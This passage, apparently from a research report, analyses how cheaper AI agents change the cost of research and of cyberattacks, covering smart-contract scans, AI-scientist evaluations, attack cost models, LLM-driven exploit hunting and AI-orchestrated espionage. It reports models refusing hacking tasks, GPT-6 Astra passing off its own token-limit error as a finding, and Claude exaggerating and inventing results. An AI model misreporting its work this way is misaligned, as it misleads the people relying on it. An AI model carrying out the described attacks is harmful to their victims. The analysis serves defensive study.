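| 900-fold | Epoch AI, fastest fall in the 2025 study | $2 | under 1 cent |

The forecast's first year has passed, and the cost of running a leading agent on a contract does not seem to have fallen 13-fold. A 13-fold drop would have cut the cost of a scan from $1.22 to about 9 cents, but the best agent in CyberChainBench, a 2026 test, cost $2.39 per contract. This doesn't refute the forecast, because CyberChainBench used different contracts and the 13-fold rate applies to the cheapest model that is as good as GPT-5 was, not to the best model. Nobody has repeated the 2025 scan with the cheapest model of that quality.

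The $134 figure is right only if the fall in prices measured on exam questions and games also holds for long runs with tools. The cheaper model must be as likely as GPT-5 to find a flaw that exists, and a matching score on a science test does not guarantee this. It must also not refuse the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with most of the hacking challenges described earlier.

The targets also have to stay equally easy. After the 2025 scan, a thief soon exploited the smaller flaw, and a well-meaning hacker recovered the money at risk from the larger one before the researchers could. If attackers and defenders can search for a thirteenth of the old cost, they will remove many of the flaws that a model of this ability can find. If only one in 13 remained, the cost per find would return to $1,738. New contracts bring new flaws, but developers can check their contracts with the same cheap agents before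 putting them on the blockchain. Longer or more complicated contracts would also take more tokens to read.

Finally, the costs that aren't tokens have to fall at the same rate, and wages don't. If each find also takes $100 of somebody's time, the total cost falls less than eightfold in the first year, from $1,838 to $234. After two years, the tokens would be 169 times cheaper but the whole find only 17 times cheaper, and labour would account for $100 of the remaining $110.

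## Whether cheaper research tasks mean faster research

The obvious way to measure the output of a search for security flaws is to count the exploitable flaws it finds, but research has no such unit. An agent can write a useless paper, repeat an existing analysis, or discover something new, and the cost of a useless paper is almost no guide to the cost of a discovery.

Early claims about cheap research were based on the cost per paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system from the Tokyo company Sakana that generates ideas in machine learning, tests them and writes up the results for about $15 per paper. Most of that went on model use, though Sakana warned that this share could change in other fields or with larger experiments.

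### A paper for six dollars

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the system themselves to study the energy use of recommender systems, which are programs that suggest films or products. The system tried 12 ideas, ten of its own and two that the researchers supplied. Coding errors stopped five, and the other seven became manuscripts.

Model use cost $42 in total, or $6 per manuscript. People also spent 25 hours on the work. A student spent 15 of those hours writing the experimental program that the system starts from, and the rest went to initial ideas and to reviewing and refining the output. Installing the system took another five hours, which the table doesn't include.

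| What counts as output | Number | Model cost each | Human hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas tried | 12 | $3.50 | 2.1 |
| Manuscripts | 7 | $6 | 3.6 |
| Manuscripts without wrong or invented numbers | 3 | $14 | 8.3 |
| Manuscripts the system's own reviewer would accept | 0 | none | none |

The system's reviewer is a poor verifier, since it also rejected nine of ten papers by humans, including four that conferences had accepted. But Beel and colleagues also thought that reputable conferences would reject the system's manuscripts. In one, the system was supposed to compare four settings of a method, but it used the same setting throughout and never reran the standard method for comparison. The new method then appeared to give better results than its design allows.

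Beel and colleagues estimate that the system works 3 to 11 times faster than a person. They assume that work of similar quality would take an undergraduate 20 to 40 hours and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. If we count installation time and only the three manuscripts with correct numbers, each took ten human hours. That is two to four times faster than the undergraduate and at best twice as fast as the researcher. At an assumed $20 an hour, those ten hours cost $200, compared with $14 for the model.

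These results are for a model from May 2024. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that a manuscript written by a later version scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop, which has lower standards than a conference. It also finds that the system does better with more computing power, so a good paper probably costs more than a bad one.

### Six months of work in twelve hours

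Some newer claims are about how much human time a system replaces. Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question and works for up to 12 hours, switching between analysing the data and reading the literature. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, report that one run is equivalent to about six months of a scientist's work.

There are two estimates of how long the system's work would take a person. The first adds up the tasks in an average run, in which the system does 166 data analyses and reads 1,500 papers. At two hours per analysis and 15 minutes per paper, a person would need 332 hours for the analyses and 375 for the reading. The total is 707 hours, or 4.1 months at 174 hours a month.

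The arithmetic is right, but the estimate counts all the work done, including work an expert might not need to do. More than half of the total is reading, and a scientist who knows the field would not read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. If 150 were enough, the estimate would fall to 2.1 months. An expert might also skip many of the analyses.

For the second estimate, Mitchener and colleagues asked collaborating academic groups how long they would have needed to reach the same findings. The seven answers averaged 6.14 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.8 to 8.4. This method comes closer to measuring output, though people who already know a finding may misjudge how long it would have taken them to reach it. At $100 an hour, the two-month difference between the estimates comes to about $35,000.

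The groups' estimates also grew more slowly than the number of cycles, roughly doubling between the fifth cycle of a run and the twentieth. If every cycle costs the same, a month of equivalent work cost about three times as much in the last 15 cycles as in the first five.

Experts checked 102 statements from three reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. The percentages for each type of statement match these counts:

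| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

A new scientific conclusion would appear in the synthesis, which is the least reliable part. Because the sample has only 19 statements, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

A user does not know which fifth of the statements is wrong. An expert who checked all 102 at the rates Mitchener and colleagues use for human work (two hours for each analysis or synthesis and 15 minutes for each claim from the literature) would need 155 hours, or almost a month. Using the 4.1-month estimate, the run would then reduce human time by at most a factor of 4.6. Real checking should be quicker because each statement links to its code or source.

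Of the seven discoveries in the paper, three reproduce results that human scientists had already obtained, and four are new contributions. In one of the three, Kosmos analysed data from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury, and reached the same main conclusion as the original team. It then tried to rule out a competing explanation but could not, because the data recorded chemical levels at a single moment and the question required measurements over time. The next step was another experiment on mice, which cheaper analysis would not speed up.

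### Four thousand problems and who checks them

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The average cost per problem solved or advanced was therefore nearly 11 times the average cost per problem tried. Outsiders can't convert this to dollars because the unreleased model has no list price. The cost of choosing 4,000 suitable problems is also unknown.

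Checking the papers is a separate expense, and other people pay much of it. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can verify. For those, a person mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If a specialist needed 20 hours for each of the other 400 or so, at $100 an hour, checking them would cost about $800,000. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error the day after posting them. Universities will pay for most of the time mathematicians spend studying the rest.

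When proofs become cheaper to produce, they can pile up waiting for review. Mathematics is still unusually well suited to fast research, because it needs no animal experiments and few large computing experiments.

### When experiments are the scarce input

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. A common one for research is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the rate of progress, L is research labour by people and agents, and C is the computing available for experiments. All three are measured relative to today, so they start at 1. The equal weights are an assumption. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more labour per unit of computing.

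The table shows what happens to progress when cheap agents multiply labour and the amount of computing stays the same.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 0.5, even unlimited labour only doubles the rate of progress, because the extra researchers have no computers on which to test their ideas. If it is 2, labour can replace computing, and adding labour can speed up progress without limit. A hundredfold increase in labour speeds research up twofold in the first case and thirtyfold in the second, and the elasticity can't be inferred from the price of an agent.

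Those who expect a bottleneck can point to the cost of experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the total for most agent runs in METR's NanoGPT test. If experiments account for 80% of a project's cost, free labour would lower that cost by only a fifth. Frontier laboratories also run much larger experiments than this test did, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

The opposing argument is that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose more informative ones, stop bad ones early, and sometimes predict a result well enough to skip the test. Davidson and Eth's 2025 analysis, for example, considers a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving AI software even though the supply of chips is fixed.

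Evidence on human time alone is not enough to show whether cheaper research tasks mean faster research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. If a project's schedule is half human work and half waiting for experiments, the same speedup in the human work would make the whole project about 1.3 times faster.

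### How well agents use experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the ability that the opposing argument depends on. They gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A second agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each run could use one H100, a type of AI chip, for 40 hours and had to finish within 120 hours of elapsed time.

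Twenty-four human experts also took part, working with the same coding agent and limits but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The baseline for each problem was the best expert's performance. If that expert took 40 chip hours to reach a given score and a model took 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the other agents and the chip, while an expert's run cost $9,123.

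That makes the agent 32 times cheaper, but only because the experiments were so small. At the paper's price of $2.50 an hour, 40 chip hours cost $100. If every run used all 40, the remaining $182 of the agent's cost was for models, and the remaining $9,023 of the expert's cost was almost entirely salary. The next table keeps the $182 and $9,023 fixed and makes the experiments more expensive.

| Computing an expert would use | Expert's total cost | Agent that needs as much computing | Agent with a multiplier of 2.3 |
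|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $9,123 | $282 (32 times cheaper) | $225 (40 times) |
| $10,000 | $19,023 | $10,182 (1.9 times) | $4,530 (4.2 times) |
| $1 million | $1,009,023 | $1,000,182 (1.01 times) | $434,965 (2.3 times) |

When experiments cost a million dollars each, cheap labour saves less than 1% of the cost, and nearly all of the agent's advantage comes from needing fewer experiments. The compute multiplier is therefore much better evidence about the pace of frontier research than the thirtyfold cost ratio. In the production function above, with an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times more labour raises progress to 1.98. Also multiplying compute by 2.3 raises it to 4.5.

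The comparison favours the human experts more than it appears to. The baseline is the best of about three experts per problem, and paying all three would cost about $27,000, while each model's multiplier is an average over all its runs, including the bad ones. Jaffe and Sherburn also did little to optimise their scaffold. In an early test, a small change to caching cut their spending on the experiment-designing model to about a fifth.

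Other features of the test favour the agent. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes and had little random noise, which is rare in frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see the rule, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model would compare with experts who could not. All experiments also ran one after another on a single chip, whereas a laboratory runs many at once on thousands of chips.

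The multiplier measures only how soon a model reaches an expert's score, so exceeding that score doesn't raise the multiplier. Models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So agents are quickly becoming a cheaper way to match good researchers' results, but their ability to produce better results is growing much more slowly.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most adjusted or combined known methods. None of the experts' submissions contained an invented component either, which weakens this result as evidence against the models. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough to make invention worthwhile.

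### Thinking instead of experimenting

TasteVal also offers some direct evidence on substitution. In one version of the test, Opus 5 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It made more numerical predictions, set out in advance when to abandon an experiment, and searched the literature more widely. Its multiplier rose by 38%, and the total cost of a run rose by 53%.

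On experiments this small, the extra thinking costs more than it saves. A factor of 1.38 saves about 28% of the computing, so $100 of extra thinking pays for itself once the experiments would otherwise cost more than about $360. The gain is uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. But if the gain is real and holds at larger scales, a laboratory short of chips for experiments could partly offset the shortage by spending more on tokens, provided those tokens don't need the same chips.

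Models' ability to predict results has improved more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, models would close 90% of that gap in October 2030. Until then, laboratories will have to run many experiments whose results a perfect forecaster could predict.

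### What the multiplier does to forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put the TasteVal trend into two existing models of AI progress and call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The first, the AI Futures Model by Kokotajlo and colleagues, allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgement alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. This happens in 51% of simulations with Kokotajlo's own assumptions and in 88% with the TasteVal trend, which also moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

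In the second, Cunningham and colleagues examine when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without help from people. They measure ability in points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. For progress to sustain itself, the effect of each extra point on research effort has to exceed 0.154. They estimate the effect at only about 0.09, but this counts just the additional research work that better agents do and leaves out better use of experiments.

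TasteVal reports that the multiplier has doubled for every 4.6 points on the index since December 2025, so each point is equivalent to about 16% more experimental computing. Jaffe and Sherburn find that if AI directs all of the experiments and no money goes to human researchers, progress becomes self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers.

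The result depends heavily on how research spending is divided. If a third of it still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Both calculations also assume that a trend measured on one chip holds in a frontier laboratory. TasteVal weakens the claim that a fixed supply of chips must stop AI from accelerating research, but it can't show that AI will accelerate it.

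### Choosing problems and finishing the job

The participants in TasteVal were given their problems, but research also involves choosing what to work on, and models seem to be worse at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated rate for another human researcher was 77%. The test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which project will succeed.

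*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing research proposals from six models with the papers that people published in the same four fields in 2026. The models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They fell well short of human researchers in both the work they cited and the ideas they stated. This method has the opposite weakness, since it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody pursued.

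If agents choose projects badly, lower prices mostly lead to more work on poor projects. Suppose an agent completes a project for a tenth of the human price, but only one in 50 of its projects produces a useful result, compared with one in ten for a person. Each useful result from the agent then costs half as much as one from a person but takes five times as many experiments.

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work, which is largely research about AI. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would expect an employee to meet all of them, so each of these outputs would need correction or rejection.

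An error in a cheap research task can lead to wasted, expensive experiments. In one pilot study of other models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models' abilities. A laboratory that accepted the finding could spend months of computing on a problem that did not exist.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's capabilities index. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. In analysing a data centre, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

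The result "none" partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. It had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. As long as Epoch removes tasks that agents can do, the rest will make agents look further from automating its work than they are. Even an output that fails the test can help, as Hong and colleagues point out, although a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

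### Company thresholds that mention cost

Some AI companies have written rules about what they will do when AI begins to automate AI research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes cost in one of its thresholds. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, was still the newest in September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026).

The framework has two levels for this risk. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers who improve AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

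An "all-inclusive" cost is the right standard for this purpose, because counting experiments, failed runs and checking can change whether the agent or the expert is cheaper. In TasteVal the agent's full cost was 1/32 of the expert's, but METR's agents cost several times as much as people for the same progress on NanoGPT.

For now, the automation level's cost condition is probably easier to meet than its condition that a model can replace "any team". The most natural reading of "any team" is every team. A model that could do 90% of every team's work would fall short, and so would one that could replace all teams but one, though either could greatly speed up research. The acceleration level would cover both cases, because it depends on the change in the rate of progress and has no cost condition.

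The cost condition could also delay a warning. Suppose a model could do every team's work, but at ten times the human cost. It would not reach the automation level, although a company with enough money and chips might still use it on its most urgent projects. If the price of that ability then fell 13-fold a year, an equally capable model would meet the condition in about 11 months. It would take longer if most of the cost came from experiments, which get cheaper more slowly than tokens do.

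Google's safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved, but that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

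## Whether cheaper attack tasks mean more attacks

For someone who hacks for money, an attack is worth making when the expected gain exceeds the all-in cost, which covers every step of the attack and not only those an agent carries out. If p is the chance of success and V is the value of a success, the condition is

p × V > T + I + M + q × F

T is the cost of the technical work, including fruitless searches and failed attempts. I is the cost of infrastructure, such as rented servers and new accounts to replace banned ones. M is the expected cost of turning access into money, for instance by negotiating a ransom and laundering the payment. The last term is the risk of arrest, where q is the chance that the attack leads to an arrest and F is the criminal's resulting loss in dollars. The published cost figures for AI agents that hack cover only part of T.

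In an invented example, an attack has a 5% chance of bringing in $40,000, so its expected gain is $2,000, just enough to break even. The criminal has a one in 1,000 chance of being arrested, which would cost them $800,000. An agent then cuts the cost of the technical work to a hundredth of what it was.

| Part of the cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | $400 | $4 |
| Infrastructure | $300 | $300 |
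| Turning access into money | $500 | $500 |
| Risk of arrest | $800 | $800 |
| Total | $2,000 | $1,604 |

The total cost falls by 19.8%, and would fall by only 20% even if the agent were free. The smallest prize worth pursuing drops from $40,000 to $32,080. If halving the prize always doubles the number of targets worth at least that much, the criminal now has 25% more targets. If all four costs had fallen 100-fold, the criminal would have 100 times as many targets.

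The increase could be larger if criminals are short of time rather than money. Suppose a gang spends ten hours on each attack, eight of them on technical work. If an agent does the technical work, the gang can make five attacks in the time one used to take, although each attack is only a fifth cheaper.

### A step that attackers could not buy

Automating the same technical step matters far more to people who can't do it themselves or pay someone else to do it. Suppose 100 people are willing to carry out the attack in the example and can do everything else it requires, but only five can do the technical step. The agent lowers costs for those five by 19.8%. It removes the only obstacle for the other 95, so the number of possible attackers rises from five to 100. The step's share of the five experts' budget doesn't predict this increase.

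Novices mostly failed RAND's hacking exercises, but agents later solved them, which suggests that agents can supply technical skill that novices lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some evidence from real crime. It describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy who each kept up campaigns against many victims. According to Anthropic, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

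A novice who can now break in still has to get paid and avoid arrest. Getting paid may not be hard, since criminals can already get ready-made tools for demanding ransoms, but avoiding arrest could be. One operator in Anthropic's report revealed several passwords and the address of a server used in the attacks. If beginners make more such mistakes than experts, q is higher for them, and the attack may still not be worth making.

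### The expensive steps in thirteen famous attacks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is a collapse in the cost of steps that used to be slow, expensive or difficult. They try to find the steps where cheaper work would matter most, and they call a step a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack.

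To estimate these shares, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's security experts what it would cost to repeat thirteen very damaging attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The experts imagined a typical Google security specialist doing the work without AI. The researchers valued that person's time at $500,000 a year and added direct expenses such as equipment. The last column below shows how much the total would fall if AI made one step 100 times cheaper.

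| Step | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Fall in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious software | 9 | 35.9% | 35.6% |
| Studying the target | 7 | 19.2% | 19.0% |
| Reaching the goal once inside | 5 | 17.6% | 17.4% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| Delivering the software | 4 | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| Controlling it from outside | 3 | 6.4% | 6.3% |
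| Installing it | 2 | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Most tests of hacking agents measure how well the agents exploit flaws, but making that step 100 times cheaper would lower the cost of an average attack by less than a tenth. Even if AI made the three most expensive steps 100 times cheaper, the attack would still cost more than a quarter of what it does now.

The shares are rough, partly because a single case, the SolarWinds espionage attack, raises the average share for reaching the goal from 11.0% to 17.6%. The thirteen attacks were also historic disasters, several of them carried out by states, so an ordinary criminal's costs may be quite different. The seven steps leave out laundering money and the risk of arrest, so each step's share of a criminal's total cost would be smaller than in the table.

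Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation with a basket of goods. A well-known weakness of a fixed basket is that it ignores people buying more of whatever gets cheaper. If studying targets becomes almost free, attackers can switch to attacks that rely on it heavily, and their costs will then fall by more than the table shows.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges chosen to match the bottlenecks. It solved 11, with its highest success rate in avoiding detection (40%) and its lowest in exploiting flaws (6.25%). They concluded that AI at that time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and did not give them breakthrough abilities. That conclusion is out of date for exploiting flaws, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on Firefox in a test a year later.

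### Attacks that scale

Whether an attack pays also depends on how its cost grows with the number of victims. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Sending the same fraudulent email to a million people is a scalable attack, and studying one company's finance department to deceive it is a targeted one. Herley told Threatpost in *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* that with scalable attacks, "you attack everyone as often as possible." Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth much more than average, and they need to be able to tell who those victims are.

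This helps explain why most people escape harm despite poor security. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of an attacker who could get into some bank accounts by knowing the name of the owner's dog. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

In this example, an agent could turn an unprofitable attack into a profitable one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person paid $15 an hour takes ten minutes to find each name. A million names then cost $2.5 million. If one name in 10,000 lets the attacker into an account, and each of those accounts yields $1,000, the attacker takes in only $100,000. An agent that finds each name for five cents would cost $50,000, leaving a profit of $50,000 before other costs. The attack still isn't fully scalable, because each victim costs something, but the cost per person is now below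 the expected gain of ten cents.

Human work later in the attack can wipe out that profit. Herley (2012) points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that attackers, like defenders, have false alarms, which for them are targets that take effort and yield nothing. Suppose the agent marks 10,000 accounts as promising, including the 100 that really open, and a person spends half an hour on each. At $15 an hour, that work adds $75,000 in costs and turns the profit into a $25,000 loss. If the agent marks only 2,000 accounts, including the same 100, the checking costs $15,000 and the attack makes $35,000.

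Herley (2016) concludes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that people who attack ordinary internet users need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of users they attack or an efficient way to find viable victims. AI agents could help with both.

### Tailored attacks at 2026 prices

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will largely free attackers from having to choose between attacking many people crudely and attacking a few with care. They expect criminals to look for easy flaws in programs with few users, which human hackers ignore because the gain would be too small. They also expect criminals to adapt their demands to what they find on each victim's computer.

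To test the first idea, Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported 54 flaws. The researchers checked each by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, and they judged that such attacks were very unlikely to be profitable at that price. They cite an average reward of $501 for similar flaws at companies with millions of users. A flaw that affects a few hundred people would be worth much less.

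The test of the second idea used the emails of 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Cheap models found about twice as many passwords as a conventional search tool, with fewer false alarms, but cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the search tool. The extra spending would be worthwhile if a password were worth more than 40 cents. A more capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked out from the emails that one employee was having an affair, information a criminal could use for blackmail. Running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars.

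Both Claude models cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, from September 2026, costs exactly a thirtieth as much. If it did the work equally well with the same number of tokens, and did not refuse, searching the 200 extensions would cost $9, or $3 per serious flaw. Reading all the Enron emails would cost about $100 if the original cost was $3,000. Over the 16 months between the paper and GPT-6 Luna, prices would fall twofold at Zhu's yearly rate and 31-fold at Roodman and Bye's, so a thirtyfold fall is fast but plausible.

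If a person takes half an hour to check each of the 54 reports, at $50 an hour, checking adds $1,350 to the cost of the search. Finding each serious flaw then costs $540 at 2025 prices and $453 at 2026 prices, a fall of only 16%. If an agent can do the checking for $1 a report, the 2026 cost falls to $21 per flaw. Newer agents can often test a suspected flaw by themselves, so $21 is probably closer than $453 to what a skilled attacker would now pay.

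The paper's finding that these attacks cost too much therefore no longer holds for the search. Whether the whole attack would be profitable is less clear. An extension with 500 users would have to yield about four cents per user to cover $21, and more to cover the cost of turning the flaw into money. A blackmailer has to contact each victim and collect the payment, and any victim might go to the police. If one victim in 500 led to an arrest that cost the blackmailer $500,000, the expected cost would be $1,000 per victim, far more than the cost of the tokens.

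Some criminals don't pay for the tokens they use, so falling prices make no difference to them. In one case that Anthropic describes, attackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it at the company's expense for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### The cost of finding and repairing flaws

Defenders can use the same agents, and *BountyBench* allows a direct comparison of what the two sides pay. Zhang and colleagues set agents three types of task on the benchmark's 40 flaws: finding a flaw without hints, exploiting a flaw given its description, and repairing a flaw given its description. The agents had up to three attempts at each task. The table shows the results for OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, which found more flaws than any other agent.

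| Task | Successes out of 40 | Token bill | Cost per success | Rewards for the successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 5 | $123 | $24.60 | $3,720 |
| Exploiting a known flaw | 19 | $34 | $1.79 | not estimated |
| Repairing a known flaw | 36 | $45 | $1.25 | $14,152 |

The paper gives token costs "per task", which seems to mean per type of task, because some of the costs are higher than a single flaw could incur under the paper's limits on run length. It also reports that agents completed repairs worth $69,508 and finds worth $9,700. These totals combine the results of eight agents, so a flaw that five agents repaired counts five times. No single agent earned more than $14,422 for repairs or $3,720 for finds.

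Finding a flaw cost about 20 times as much as repairing one, and attackers and defenders both have to find flaws first. Once a flaw was found, their costs were similar. These 2025 results therefore give no reason to think that cheaper tokens favour one side, but the results leave out much of the work of defence. A repair counted as a success if it blocked the known attack and the program still passed its tests, but somebody also has to review the repair and install it on every affected machine. The rewards measure what companies pay for reports and repairs. Zhang and colleagues note that these amounts do not measure the harm an attack could do.

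A defender has to repair every flaw because an attacker needs only one, but repeated searches can make up for much of this disadvantage. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each run of an agent has an 80% chance of finding each one. If the defender makes one run and repairs everything it finds, an attacker who then makes one run has an 83% chance of finding a remaining flaw. If the defender makes three runs first, that chance falls to 6%. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the defender finishes the repairs before the attacker starts. If the agent always overlooks the same flaws, an attacker using it will find even fewer, but a different agent might find the ones it overlooks.

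In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) imagine software companies continuously finding and fixing flaws, so that most are gone before a program reaches its users, though they call this speculation. They also warn that an agent does not have to be better than a human hacker in every way, because an advantage in speed or scale alone can be enough.

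### Who can afford to search

Attackers and defenders can have very different incentives to search for flaws, even when the search costs them the same. In Xiao and colleagues' scan of 2,849 smart contracts, each usable flaw cost $1,738 to find, or $3,476 if rivals found half of the flaws first. Suppose a thief and an honest researcher are such rivals and use the same agent, and that the thief takes the full value of a flaw while the researcher receives a reward of 10% of that value.

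| Who searches | What a find brings | Average value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | The full value | $3,476 |
| Honest researcher | A reward of 10% | $34,760 |
| Owner, before releasing the contract | Avoiding the full loss | $1,738 |

The thief can break even on flaws worth a tenth of what the researcher needs. Stealing $100,000 would also pay for about 82,000 more scans at $1.22 each, while a $10,000 reward would pay for about 8,200. If laundering and other expenses took 30% of the stolen money, the thief's break-even value would rise to about $5,000, a seventh of the researcher's.

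The tenfold gap comes entirely from the assumed reward and does not apply to the contract's owner. The owner stands to lose everything and can search before anyone else has access, so they break even on flaws worth half as much as a thief would need. This assumes a thief would otherwise have found the flaw and taken all the money. The two flaws in the scan were worth an average of $1,847, so only the owners would have come out ahead. Defence is therefore affordable if owners pay for the search themselves, but many will not, and outside researchers can afford to look only for valuable flaws.

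Rewards don't always go to honest people, either. Anthropic reports that one attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted.

### States, secrecy and speed

The profit condition is of little use for predicting the behavior of attackers who do not want money. A state that wants another government's military plans may be willing to spend millions of dollars on one target, so reducing the computing bill from $10,000 to $100 would hardly affect its decision. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues left states out of their analysis for this reason, and thought the models of early 2025 would probably give states little extra ability.

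Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, leaving 10% to 20% for people. If the operators' time had been the only limit, the same team could therefore have handled five to ten times as much work as without AI.

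In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a victim's data, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes. People also chose the targets and decided which data to take. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so someone had to check its work.

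The estimate of 10% to 20% may understate the human work. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and it found signs that the group passed its access to other teams, whose hours the estimate probably leaves out. The report also gives no costs, so it is evidence of how much labour an agent can replace, but not of whether the campaign was cheap.

Attackers who use a company's model risk being detected and cut off. Anthropic noticed the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims. An attacker who values secrecy might therefore prefer a less capable model on private hardware, even if it cost many times as much per success.

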